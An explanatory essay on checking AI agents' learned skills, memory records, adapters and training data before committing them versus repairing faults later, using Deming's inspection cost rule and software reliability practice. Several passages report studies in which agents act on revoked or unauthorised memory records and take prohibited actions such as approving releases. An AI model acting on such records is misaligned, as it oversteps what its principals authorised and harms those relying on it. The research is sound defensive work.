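# Checking learned components before they enter an AI system, or repairing them afterwards

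## What counts as a learned component, a commit and a repair

AI systems increasingly continue to learn after release and keep what they learn. An agent, a language model that works through a task by calling software tools, may write down a procedure that worked and reuse it later. Memory systems turn conversations into records about the user. Developers train adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves, and they train new models on text that older models wrote. Each of these additions affects later work, so a fault in one can recur every time it is used. Developers can test each item before adding it, or add everything immediately and repair the items that prove faulty.

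The clearest example of a learned component is a skill that an agent writes for itself. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a skill as a reusable module with four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). C is a condition that takes the current observation and goal and returns 1 if the skill applies and 0 if not. The policy π picks the next action, or calls another skill, based on the observation and the history so far. T determines when the skill has finished. R is the interface (a name, parameters and a return type) through which other programs call it. A skill differs from a plain tool such as a web search, which makes no decisions of its own, from a plan, which usually lasts one session, and from an episodic memory, which records what happened rather than how to act. A skill can be stored as a directory with one file of instructions for the agent and, optionally, some scripts (*Scientific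 Agent Skills*, 2026).

Such skills vary in quality. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which skills curated by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the models generated themselves lowered pass rates by 1.3 points.

### One skill, from task to library

Suppose a user asks an agent how much rain fell in Leeds last March. The agent fetches the daily readings from a weather service, adds them up and answers. It then turns those steps into a short program, with the city and month as parameters, and saves it for later tasks. The program wrongly counts a day as dry if the weather station sent no reading. Leeds had a full set of readings, so the first answer was right.

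*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that works this way, with many tasks drawn from public web services. The agent first lists the skills in its library and tries any that fits. If none fits, or if the skill fails, the agent solves the task with basic tools and keeps the sequence of calls that worked. It rewrites that sequence as a general program, runs the program in a controlled environment and calls a function named `save_skill` to store it. With the library, GPT-5.2 completed 114 of 126 tasks instead of 109, and its average use of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, fell from 1.23 million to 0.26 million per task.

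The call to `save_skill` lets any later task find and run the rainfall program, including tasks about stations with gaps in their data. Before the call, the program exists only in one working session and would disappear when that session ended.

A *learned component* is anything that learning or a model has produced and that a system stores and reuses: a skill, a memory record, an adapter, a model version or a training example. The *persistent system* is the store or model that keeps components and lets them affect later behaviour. A *candidate* is a component that an agent or developer has proposed but the system does not yet store for general use. *Commit*, or *admission*, is the step at which the candidate becomes part of the persistent system. The *incumbent* is the version of the system in use before that step, which in this example is the library without the rainfall program.

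*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, expresses the same boundary in notation. A commit is the transition from Lₜ, the library at time t, to Lₜ₊₁. An edit only produces a candidate, which a verification function ν scores 1 or 0. The library changes if its admission policy then accepts the candidate. Retrieving a skill does not count as a transition, since it changes the model's input during one task and leaves the library unchanged. A system that accepts every new skill does change over time, but Li calls it an unfiltered append-only store.

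*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends this account to memory, workflows and model weights. In its model, a proposal mechanism generates a set of possible updates, a policy selects one or none, and an update operator then commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the selected update. The paper scores an update's usefulness separately from whether it is permitted. The rainfall program may have been added because it answered one question well, but that is little evidence about whether other tasks should rely on it.

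### What a check before the commit does

An *admission check*, also called *pre-commit verification*, is a test that a candidate must pass before commit. The *verifier* carries out the check and can be a test suite, a measured run, a model acting as judge, a proof checker or a person. In *SkillCraft* the verifier is a program that parses the code and rejects anything with invalid syntax. When a run fails, it returns the error message and the inputs, so that the agent can tell a coding mistake from a wrong parameter. It also looks for silent failures, and rejects a skill if, for example, more than half of its output fields hold "Unknown", "None" or 0.

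The rainfall program would pass all of this, because its code parses and runs and its totals are plausible numbers. A faulty candidate that passes the check is a *false acceptance*. The check can also turn away a sound candidate, which is a *false rejection*. For example, a sound skill that lists daily rainfall for a desert city would return mostly zeros, and the verifier would reject it under the same rule.

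A better check would be to remove ten days from a month of data, run the program on the rest, and compare its total with the known correct answer. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) includes tests of roughly this kind on synthetic data, which examine whether a skill handles controlled inputs correctly and gives stable outputs under fixed conditions. Testing stability alone would not expose the fault, because the program returns the same wrong total every time.

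If the check catches the fault, only the save fails. The agent goes back to its draft, and there is nothing to undo because no later task has used the program. Some systems replace the single yes-or-no decision with *staged admission*, which first allows a candidate limited use, then promotes or removes it based on the evidence.

### The four steps of repair

*Post-hoc repair* means finding a faulty component after commit, removing or correcting it, and undoing its effects. For the rainfall program, repair takes four steps, and any one of them can fail even if the others succeed.

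A repair can start only after somebody notices the fault. The program doesn't crash, a total that is too low looks like a dry month, and a log would still record the runs as successful. To notice the fault, someone has to compare the totals with another source or already know that one is wrong.

Someone must then find the component that caused the error. Suppose the agent has meanwhile written another skill, which ranks cities by drought risk and calls the rainfall program. A wrong ranking could come from either skill, the weather service or the model's own reasoning. In the *SkillCraft* experiments, Chen and colleagues found that nesting skills in this way spread errors further and made debugging take more work, even when the individual skills usually ran successfully. Li points out that ordinary version control helps only partly, because it records who edited a file and when, but not which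 task or test justified admitting the skill.

The next step is to remove or correct the component. A store can record an outdated fact as invalid and still return it to an agent, which may then act on it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five agent-memory systems, several of which keep outdated facts and mark them as invalid. They loaded each system with a revoked policy and its replacement, for instance an old rule that one reviewer is enough to approve a software release. They then asked an ordinary question and let an agent act on the records returned. In the two configurations that returned both records, the revoked one ranked first in every scenario. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). They received the text of each record but not the mark showing that it was invalid. One of the two configurations had a protective filter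 switched off that the product ships with, so the figure shows what happens when the mark isn't enforced, not how every product behaves by default.

The last part of a repair is undoing what the fault caused. A *derived component* is one that the system produced with the help of an earlier component and that may inherit its fault. Examples are the drought-ranking skill and the memory record "March was dry in Hull", which the agent wrote after running the program. Correcting the program also corrects the ranking the next time the skill runs, because the skill calls the program each time. The memory record stays wrong until someone deletes it. Changing the store cannot correct a report that the agent has already sent to a client.

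In their safety survey, Chen and colleagues treat blocking an event, repairing an object and repairing its descendants as three different outcomes, and they judge the evidence for the last to be sparse. They say recovery may have to cover many things, including summaries, search indexes, cached plans, permissions and external outputs. They also advise operators to isolate a faulty component and record its lineage before deleting it, since deletion may destroy the evidence needed to trace its descendants.

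An operator can also fix the consequences of an error without fixing its cause. If they correct the client's report but not the program, they will have to correct the same error next month.

### What resembles a repair

A revision counts as post-hoc repair only if it comes after commit. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an earlier revision, made to a robot program for handling a moka pot. The gripper closed beside the handle, and a new angle of approach fixed this, first on the trials used for debugging and then on held-out trials. The program was worth storing only after both succeeded. Because the fix came before any other task could depend on the faulty version, there was nothing to trace or undo. *Scientific Agent Skills* involves revision both before and after commit. Its maintainers review and test a language model's draft, and later revise the skill as they learn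 where it fails. The two kinds of edit may look identical in the file, but users' agents may have followed the faulty text before the later edits are made.

An output filter checks what the agent is about to do and blocks it if it looks wrong. The filter doesn't change the store, so the same record is still there for the next task. Shen and colleagues gave such a filter the revoked texts to compare against, which they say no real deployment has, and agents still took the unsafe action in 18.1% of trials.

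Filtering at retrieval gives far better protection. When the store withheld every record with a revocation mark, unsafe actions fell to 0 of 1,620, and Shen and colleagues recommend this as the default. But the fault remains in the store. When they ran one product twice on identical data, changing only one retrieval setting, 39 of 81 combinations of scenario and model went from safe to unsafe, and none went the other way. Filtering also requires visible marks, and one of the five systems does not expose its marks to applications built on it. And a filter can withhold the wrong record. An early version of the team's guard, working without dates, hid the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

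A *rollback* restores an earlier saved state of the whole system. Suppose the agent saved the faulty rainfall program on Monday and 40 good skills by Friday. Restoring Sunday's library removes both the program and the 40 skills. The operator doesn't need to locate the fault exactly, only to choose a date before it. The rollback also removes any faulty components derived from the program within the same store, but it doesn't recall the report already sent to the client.

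If the history survives, replaying it to rebuild the store is a less drastic option. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies memories that wrongly imply permission to act. In its benchmark, rebuilding memory from history improved both safety and usefulness, but it required extra computation, and the benefit depended on when the memory was rebuilt.

### Five kinds of component

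Every kind of learned component has a boundary between candidate and committed, but what a verifier can examine depends heavily on the kind. Li notes that executable skills can be tested and run on trial, lessons in plain language can usually be judged only by later success, and adapters can be tested only through their behaviour.

| Component | What commit means | What a check can inspect | What removal requires |
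|---|---|---|---|
| Skill file | The library saves the file, and later tasks can retrieve it | Instructions and code, line by line; trial runs; results on prepared inputs | Deleting or replacing the file and its copies; reviewing skills and records that came from it |
| Memory record | The store writes the record, and ordinary retrieval can return it | Wording, source, date, conflicts with other records | Deleting the record itself, its index entries and any summaries or later records that repeat it |
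| Adapter | The operator makes the adapter available to the running model, or merges it into the weights | Origin, training data, behaviour on test tasks with and without it | Unloading it, or restoring the weights from before the merge; clearing cached state; testing again |
| Model version | The operator sends live work to the new version | Training records; behaviour compared with the incumbent | Sending work back to the old version; reviewing data, skills and records that the faulty version produced |
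| Training example | The training set takes in the example, which affects behaviour once a model trains on it | Text, source, label, correctness of the answer | Before training, deletion; after training, deletion plus retraining or some other change to every affected model |

Chen and colleagues propose that the reviewer of an update to model weights ask for documentation as well as test results. The documentation would cover the update's origin, its base model, the tasks and tools it is meant for, and a way to roll it back. They count a rollback of weights as global only if inherited adapters, cached state and downstream agents also pass tests afterwards.

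### Hard cases

Some systems store a doubtful record and mark it "untrusted". Whether this counts as a commit depends on what the mark does. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a remembered claim and a task that encouraged them to act on it. In half the cases the user had made the claim and acting on it was correct, while in the other half it came from a source with no right to authorise the action.

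With no indication of source, the models took the prohibited action in 50.3% of cases. Naming the source in the text of the memory reduced this to 40.5%. A general warning that memories may be unreliable reduced it to 26.2%, but success on the legitimate tasks fell from 49.4% to 26.1%, so the warning mostly discouraged the models from using memory at all. Correct labels in a structured field worked best, with prohibited actions in 2.7% to 5.8% of cases and 53.9% success on legitimate tasks. Results still varied by model, and GPT-5.4 mini took the prohibited action in 33.1% of cases when given the label but no source in the text.

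A record that ordinary retrieval can return is committed, whatever its label, because it can affect what the agent does. If software withholds the record from every ordinary task until it passes a check, the record remains a candidate, even if it is stored on the same disk as committed records. Software may also let the agent use a record to answer questions but not to authorise payments. That record is committed for answering questions and a candidate for authorising payments.

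If an agent rewrites a skill each time it uses it, every saved rewrite is a new commit. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark of agents that build up skills over many tasks, instructs the agent to review each finished task and update any relevant skill already in the library. The rewritten skill is the candidate, the library with the old text is the incumbent, and a check that the old text passed does not count for the new text. A rewrite that the agent uses once and discards is not a commit. A rewrite may also remove the rainfall fault by luck, perhaps because the agent tidied up how the skill handles dates. That would correct the component without anyone having noticed the fault, and the record about Hull would stay in memory.

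Finally, an operator may train a model on an example once and then delete the example. This removes the example from the training set, but the model version is a separate, derived component and retains whatever it learned from the example. Deletion would have been a complete repair before the training run, but afterwards it doesn't change the model, and it makes the affected models harder to find if there is no record of which runs used the example. Some training systems stream examples past the model without storing any. The example then never becomes a stored component, and the update to the weights is the only commit, so any check on the example has to come before that update.

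## The argument for checking first and its cost condition

An operator pays for an admission check on every candidate, but pays for a repair only when a component proves faulty. If one skill in ten is faulty, nine out of ten checks find nothing. The argument for checking everything anyway has five premises:

1. A material share of candidates is faulty.
2. An admitted fault costs more the longer it stays in the persistent system.
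3. Some admitted faults are impossible to remove completely.
4. A check can separate good candidates from bad ones at a bearable cost.
5. All this remains true over many admissions and as conditions change.

If all five conditions hold, a system that checks candidates before committing them should lose less, on average, than one that admits everything and repairs it later. The conditions may hold for one store and not for another.

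If nearly all candidates are sound, the checks will probably be more of a burden than the faults they prevent. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which skills written by models slightly lowered agents' pass rates, which suggests that unreviewed skills are less reliable than that. But the average change in pass rate doesn't show how many of the skills were faulty.

If a fault costs no more after six months than on its first day, it makes sense to wait, because ordinary use will expose some faults without separate checks and the operator can repair only those. But there are good reasons to expect the cost to rise. Du (2026) points out in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that an agent's stored records shape its decisions, which determine what it stores next, so one bad record can affect many later steps. Deming (1971) describes the same problem in factories in *Some Statistical Logic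 in the Management of Quality*: a worker who receives a defective part can do everything right and still turn out a defective product. If each skill in a library has a 90% chance of being sound, a new skill that calls five of them has only a 59% chance that all five are. Software developers have long argued about how steeply costs rise in practice.

If operators can remove every fault completely, the argument for checking first is weaker and holds only if the check costs less than repair, which it may well do. If they can't, as may be the case once a model has trained on a bad example, some of the loss remains however much they spend later.

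A check that can't tell good candidates from bad only makes the library smaller. Some components are hard to check at all, which Du says is true of consolidation, the step in which a memory system turns many separate episodes into one general rule. Passing a check also proves less than failing one. Deming notes in *Fuera de crisis*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, that early tests of components can show that a system will be unsatisfactory but can't guarantee that the components will work together.

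The last premise matters because the other four may be true in the first month and false a year later. Faults accumulate even with a fairly good check. If 10% of 1,000 candidates are faulty and the check catches 80% of the faulty ones, 20 faulty components still enter the store.

### Deming's rule for incoming parts

A factory that buys parts faces much the same choice. It can inspect the parts when they arrive, or send them all to the production line and repair the products that fail. Deming's *Out of the Crisis* gives a rule for finding the cheaper policy.

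He makes four assumptions. The rule covers one kind of part at a time. The factory tests every finished product before it leaves. A defective part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does. Finally, the supplier provides spare parts to replace the defective ones.

Let p be the average share of defective parts and k₁ the cost of inspecting one part. Let k₂ be the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a product that failed because of a defective part. Replacing a defective part means testing spares until one passes, which costs k = k₁/(1 − p) on average. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter on quality control, gives the average cost per part under each policy:

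- Inspect every part: k₁ + p·k
- Inspect no parts: p·(k₂ + k)

Both costs include p·k because the factory has to replace a defective part whenever it finds one. The remaining cost is k₁ for inspecting everything and p·k₂ for inspecting nothing. So inspecting everything is cheaper when p is greater than k₁/k₂, and inspecting nothing is cheaper when p is smaller.

The newsletter gives two of Deming's examples. A television maker spent $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing every circuit would save money only if more than 1 in 100 were defective. Only 15 in 100,000 were, so testing them all lost the company about 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking every transaction would save money if more than 1 in 2,000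 contained a mistake. The actual rate was 1 in 1,000, so checking every transaction saved an average of 25 cents on each, though the same error rate would not have justified testing at the television factory.

Inspecting only a sample does not work as a compromise between the two policies. Deming assumes that the supplier's process is in statistical control, meaning that defects vary only at random around a stable average. The sampled parts then provide no information about the rest of the delivery. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calculates how little protection sampling gives against a supplier that delivers 1,000 parts a day and has a record of 3 defective parts per million. Without inspection, a delivery with a defective part arrives about once every 249 days. To lengthen that interval to 499 days, the buyer has to inspect 510 of the 1,000 parts.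 Similarly, an operator who checks one skill in twenty leaves any faults in the other nineteen in place, although the results help to estimate p.

Deming warns that the "no inspection" rule is not for buyers who don't know their defect rate. They need records showing that the rate is below break-even, and they need to keep watching it in case it rises. Papadakis, a supervisor of manufacturing inspection, analysed several factory processes and found that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. The goal was to improve each process until inspection could stop, but several went a long time without reaching that point and needed full inspection indefinitely. The defect rate of an agent's new skills is probably less stable than that of a factory's parts, since a new model or a new kind of task can change it suddenly.

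The costs in the rule aren't fixed either. In his 1971 lecture, Deming describes a calculation in which the cheapest way to reach a required reliability was to give each inspector only 60 items a day. This was the best policy only for the existing conditions. Instead of hiring more inspectors, the statistician suggested better supervision and changes to the physical conditions, and the best workload then tripled. Similarly, a developer whose check costs too much can look for a cheaper one before giving up on checking.

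### When the check makes mistakes

Deming's basic rule assumes that inspection is always right. An admission check can miss faulty candidates and reject sound ones, so the condition needs more terms:

- p is the share of candidates that are faulty.
- s is the chance that the check catches a faulty candidate.
- f is the false rejection rate, the chance that the check turns away a sound candidate.
- c is the cost of checking one candidate.
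- v is the value of a sound component.
- D is the total cost of an admitted fault: the harm it does, the work of finding and repairing it, and any damage that repair leaves behind.

If the system admits everything, the average gain per candidate is (1 − p)·v − p·D. With a check, it is (1 − p)·(1 − f)·v − p·(1 − s)·D − c. The check is worth having if the second amount is larger than the first, which simplifies to

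p·s·D > c + (1 − p)·f·v

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. The right side is the cost of running the check plus the value of the sound components it wrongly rejects. A perfect check has s = 1 and f = 0, so the condition becomes p > c/D, which is Deming's rule with c in place of k₁ and D in place of k₂.

Suppose that only an engineer's time matters, measured in minutes. One skill in ten is faulty (p = 0.1). The check catches 80% of the faulty skills (s = 0.8), rejects 10% of the sound ones (f = 0.1) and takes 2 minutes (c = 2). A sound skill saves 5 minutes over its lifetime (v = 5). The right side is then 2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 2.45, and the left side is 0.08·D. The check saves time overall if an admitted fault wastes more than about 31 minutes.

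So far the check has been compared only with admitting everything, but the operator can also admit nothing and keep the incumbent as it is, with no gain or loss. The check beats that policy only if its net gain is positive, which in the example requires D to be below about 102 minutes. Above that, the time spent checking and the time lost to the few faults the check misses together outweigh the value of the sound skills it admits. The table shows both limits for other values of p and s, with c, f and v unchanged.

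| Faulty share p | Chance of catching a fault s | Checking beats admitting everything if D is above | Checking beats admitting nothing if D is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 312 minutes | 1,228 minutes |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 31 minutes | 102 minutes |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 10 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 26 minutes | 410 minutes |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 41 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 61 minutes | 34 minutes |

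When faults are ten times rarer, each one has to waste about ten times as much time before checking is worthwhile. Using a weak check can be worse than not checking. At s = 0.4, checking is never the best policy, whatever the value of D. The operator should admit everything if D is at most 45 minutes and nothing if it is higher. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.95 hardly changes the lower limit on D for checking but quadruples the upper one, so better checks matter most where each fault wastes a lot of time. A more valuable component raises both limits. If a sound skill saves 50 minutes instead of 5, checking is the best policy for any D between 81 and 1,925 minutes.

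The formula counts a rejected sound candidate as a complete loss. In practice, an agent can often revise the skill and resubmit it, so the loss from a false rejection may be less than v.

Using a single average for D is riskier. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates are faulty. Eight have syntax errors, which crash on first use and take 3 minutes each to fix. The other two return wrong totals without an error message, like the rainfall program, and take 300 minutes each. The average D is 62 minutes, twice the threshold. A syntax check catches the eight, so s is 0.8. But the check saves only 24 minutes of repairs and takes 200 minutes to run on all 100 candidates. To avoid this mistake, the operator has to estimate the saving separately for each kind of fault and add up the results.

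### Estimating the faulty share and the cost of a fault

A short record without any faults is weak evidence that p is low. Baudin uses Laplace's rule of succession to make this point about suppliers. If n of the last N deliveries were defect-free, and every defect rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next delivery is defect-free is (n + 1)/(N + 2). By the same rule, if the first eight skills are all sound, the next has a 90% chance of being sound, so p is still 0.1. It takes 98 sound skills in a row to bring p down to 0.01.

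D is harder to estimate. Baudin accepts the logic of Deming's rule but objects that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to quantify, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. He is more confident that a defect does more damage the further it travels before anyone detects it. D also depends on what the system is for. Du contrasts a medical triage agent, for which a missed allergy record could be life-threatening, with a casual recipe recommender. The two could run identical memory software, with the same p and s, and only the medical agent might need a check.

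However, the operator only needs to judge whether D is above or below the threshold, not calculate D exactly. This may be obvious for a skill that formats dates in a private notebook or one that sends payments.

### The case for fast repair

Reliability engineers have a good argument for putting the effort into repair instead. They measure a service by its availability, the share of time for which it works as specified. Patterson (2002), in *An Introduction to Dependability*, gives the formula

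availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to repair. Engineers often write MTBF, the mean time between failures, in place of MTTF. Strictly speaking, Patterson defines MTBF as the sum of the two times, but the difference is small when repairs are quick.

A service that runs for 100 hours between failures and takes 1 hour to repair has an availability of 100/101, or 99.0%. Doubling the time between failures raises this to 200/201, or 99.5%. Halving the repair time gives 100/100.5, which is the same. Either change cuts downtime from about 87 hours a year to about 44. So if it is easier to save half an hour on each repair than to prevent half of all failures, money is better spent on repair.

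Patterson, Brown, Broadwell and colleagues (2002), in *Recovery Oriented Computing*, built a research programme on this idea. They treat hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as facts to cope with, and concentrate on making repairs faster. Operator error is the leading cause of outages in their data from Internet sites, and testing software before release does little to prevent it.

In the earlier paper *Embracing Failure*, Brown and Patterson (2001) argue that prevention depends on assumptions that no longer hold for Internet services: that hardware and software almost never fail, that engineers can predict how they will fail, and that maintenance introduces no errors. They give the example of Google's search engine, which then ran on a cluster of about 8,000 machines. Memory faults affected only about 1% of the machines in a year, but that meant more than one failure a week.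 They also draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small failures in complex systems combine in ways nobody foresees. Perrow's argument is a serious objection to relying on admission checks, because a check that examines one skill at a time is unlikely to reveal what happens when three skills and an outdated memory record interact.

Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, adds that repair times are easier to verify than times between failures. Almost no customer could test the 120-year mean time to failure that manufacturers quoted for disks, but anyone can time a repair that takes hours. He also argues that many short failures do less harm than one long one. An outage in April 2002 disrupted most of eBay's services for 280 minutes. Six minutes of downtime every week would have given about the same availability, but each interruption would have affected far fewer users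 and probably not made the news.

The project also developed tools for several steps of a repair. Pinpoint tracked requests through a service and compared failed requests with successful ones to find the faulty component. One team restarted only the affected parts of a satellite ground station's software, which made recovery three to four times faster. Another was adding an undo function to a mail server so that an administrator could reverse a mistake that would otherwise lose data. An agent's skill library could use all three techniques.

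Teams use error budgets to set how much failure they will tolerate and to decide when they can release new versions. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* defines the budget as one minus the availability target, so a service with a target of 99.99% may fail 0.01% of the time. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its book on running large services, gives the example of a service that aims to answer 99.999% of queries in a quarter, which leaves a budget of 0.001%. A problem that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries to fail uses up a fifth of that budget. Developers may release new versions as long as some budget remains. When it runs out, releases stop for a time while the team puts more work into testing and resilience.

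The same chapter weighs the cost of reliability much as Deming weighs the cost of inspection. For a service that earns $1 million, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, and a team that spends more loses money. An agent's operator could apply the error budget to learned components, admitting new skills freely while failures stay within the limit and adding checks when they exceed it. The operator would not need to estimate p and D for every skill in advance, because the failures would show when checks were needed.

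### Silent faults and incomplete repairs

All this assumes that somebody notices the failure and that repair restores the previous state. According to Brown and Patterson, a recovery-oriented system must detect failures quickly, before they spread. It should also help to locate the cause, and operators must test its repair mechanisms regularly, because recovery code often contains bugs. They present recovery as a complement to well-tested software, which reduces how often recovery is needed.

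A silent fault doesn't meet these conditions. In Patterson's terms, a fault is a defect in a component, and a failure occurs when the service departs from its specification. A programming mistake is a latent fault until the system runs the code containing it. The rainfall program's mistake is latent while every weather station has complete data. Once a station misses some days, the service fails, but it keeps running and nobody begins a repair.

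Unnoticed failures greatly reduce availability. If the same service has 100 hours between failures and needs 1 hour of repair work, but each failure goes unnoticed for 30 days, the time to repair, counted from the moment of failure, is 721 hours. Availability is then 100/821, or 12%. Halving the repair work to 30 minutes leaves it at 12%, while doubling the time between failures raises it to 22%. Shortening the time to repair is still as effective as the formula implies, but almost all of that time is the wait until somebody notices, which faster tools for fixing skills don't shorten. To shorten the wait, the operator would have to check the skills' results, so repairing skills afterwards would still require checking.

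Error budgets fail in the same way. If the monitoring software counts a request as successful whenever the program returns a number, the wrong rainfall totals don't use up any of the budget. The service looks healthy, so the operator keeps admitting new skills without checks.

Deming's rule also depends on faults being detected eventually. His factory tests every finished product, so "no inspection" only postpones the test, and no defective product ships. Agents seldom have an equivalent final test. Deming does discuss latent defects, such as flaws in chrome plating, which are very expensive to detect in advance and which customers often discover months later. He advises improving the process so that fewer occur. For an agent, this might mean giving it a tested routine for handling missing data instead of letting it write a new one each time.

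Even when somebody notices a failure, service may resume before the damage is undone. Google compares two failures in an application that stores contacts. In one, profile pictures sometimes don't load. In the other, the application shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Both may produce the same number of errors, but Google considers the second serious enough to justify shutting down the whole service while engineers investigate. Under the availability formula, the failure ends when the service works again. But the stranger has still seen the contacts, just as the agent's memory still contains a dry March in Hull after somebody has corrected the rainfall program. D has to include this kind of damage, which the time to repair doesn't measure.

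## What software review and release practice shows

Software developers have argued for fifty years about the second premise, that a fault let into a system costs more to correct the longer it stays there. The engineer Barry Boehm published the claim in 1976 and gave it its best-known form in his 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*. His chart plots the relative cost of correcting a fault against the phase in which developers find it. In one widely cited version, a mistake in the requirements costs 1 unit to correct if developers fix it immediately, 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. For large projects, the chart shows the cost rising about a hundredfold before customers receive the software.

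Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the claim back to its data. Boehm's curve is based on data from large systems built at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. The original studies did not publish their data points, and in two of them it is unclear whether "cost" means hours of work or money. Nearly every later citation leads back to Boehm's book. One article lists nine supporting studies, but only Boehm's used real project data, and four of the others were invented examples.

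The other evidence is mixed. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixing a fault after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as fixing it early in large projects, but they gave no raw figures. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. Boehm himself found that the cost of fixing faults rose less steeply with delay in small projects.

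### Repair times in 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, medical devices and engineering design tools. The median project had six people and lasted 61 days. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their working time in minutes and record when each fault arose and when they removed it.

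The researchers estimated the time per fault by dividing the working time spent on a review or test by the number of faults it removed. That time covers noticing the fault, preparing a fix and checking it. The table gives the median in minutes. A unit test runs one piece of code alone, an integration test runs it together with other pieces, and a system test covers the whole product.

| Where the fault arose | Found in the first review | Found in unit test | Found in integration test | Found in system test |
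|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Some late repairs took longer, but far less than fifty times as long. The statistical tests, which disregarded very small effects, found only one reliable increase. Faults from the planning phase took 8 minutes to remove in a requirements review and 24 minutes in a unit test, a threefold increase. For slower repairs, measured at the 90th percentile, the largest increase was also threefold.

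Whether an early check is worth running depends on how much longer a late repair takes. The check in the earlier example takes the equivalent of 2.45 minutes per skill, including the value of the sound skills it rejects, and catches 80% of faults when one skill in ten is faulty. Menzies's teams took 10 minutes to remove a coding fault in the first review and 16 minutes in acceptance testing, the final test with users. If catching a fault early saves only that 6-minute difference, the check saves about half a minute of repair per skill, so it isn't worth running. If a late repair takes fifty times as long as an early one, the check saves about 39 minutes per skill.

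However, the flat curve comes from teams that reviewed their work at every stage and removed 44% of faults before coding began. Menzies and colleagues note that the Team Software Process is meant to reduce risk, and they don't extend their result to projects that work differently. These projects therefore don't show that a team could skip its reviews without spending more effort on repairs.

The data also cover only working time before delivery, so the study provides little evidence about D, the total loss from an admitted fault, when most of that loss is harm to users.

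Menzies and colleagues suggest several hypotheses that could reconcile their result with Boehm's, all of which they say still need testing. The effect may be a relic of punched-card programming, or it may occur only in some projects or only in very large systems. Modern tools and methods may also have made late changes easier.

The usual explanation for Boehm's curve suggests that the cost of fixing a fault depends on how much work others have built on it. Changing one sentence in a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation. On this account, time matters only because more work usually accumulates. Menzies and colleagues similarly say that an aircraft carrier's basic design may be too expensive to change late, while its radar displays can be changed cheaply if their interfaces are well defined.

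The same should apply to a skill library. If nothing depends on the rainfall program, correcting it in June takes about as long as correcting it in January. The second premise is therefore strong for components that others build on but weak for isolated ones.

### The same check before or after commit

Boehm's curve compares different kinds of checks at different phases. Some software teams choose whether to apply much the same check before or after a change enters the shared code, and their choice is closer to the one an agent's operator faces.

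The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, has names for both policies. Under *review-then-commit*, other developers must approve a change before it enters the shared code, normally with three votes in favour and no veto. Under *commit-then-review*, a developer with the right to commit adds the change at once. Others can review it afterwards, and the developer must withdraw it if it is vetoed on technical grounds.

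Review-then-commit delays good changes until someone reviews them. Commit-then-review lets people build on unreviewed code, and a change that nobody reads stays in. Apache's web server project uses commit-then-review for its development branch and review-then-commit for the stable branches it releases from. Developers who use the development branch can expect some breakage and know how to undo it, but people who run a release on their own servers may not. Commit-then-review also depends on an earlier check of the person, since contributors have to earn the right to commit, whereas a newly released model that writes skills has no track record to check.

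Google similarly runs fast, reliable automated tests before a change enters the shared code, and many slower ones afterwards. Testing afterwards can take much less computing because one run can cover many changes. Suppose a set of tests takes an hour and 50 changes arrive. Testing each change separately takes 50 hours of computing, while testing them all together takes one. If the combined test fails because of a single change, engineers can find it by repeatedly halving the list, which takes at most six more runs.

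The saving is largest when failures are rare. It requires that engineers can easily withdraw a bad change and that a test gives the same result each time, because a wrong result in any of the six runs sends the search into the wrong half of the list.

Testing changes one at a time can also miss failures that occur only when two changes are combined. For example, one developer might change the rainfall program to report centimetres instead of millimetres while another writes a drought skill that expects millimetres. Each change passes when tested against the current library, and the edits don't appear to conflict because they are in different files. Once both are in the library, the drought skill reads centimetres as millimetres and underestimates every city's rainfall by a factor of ten.

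A *merge queue* prevents this by testing each change together with the changes ahead of it. But if each change waits for the one before it, the queue soon becomes too long. Testing them all at once requires a separate test run for every combination of earlier changes passing or failing. The first change needs one run, the second needs two, the third needs four, and ten changes need 1,023 in total. Uber's merge queue, SubmitQueue, predicts which changes are likely to pass and runs the most probable combinations first.

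Such predictions work best when nearly all changes pass. If each change has an independent 95% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that the nine changes ahead of the tenth all pass, so testing that combination early is usually worthwhile. At 70%, that chance falls to 4%. If the queue held skills from an unreliable model, much of the computing would go to testing combinations that never occur.

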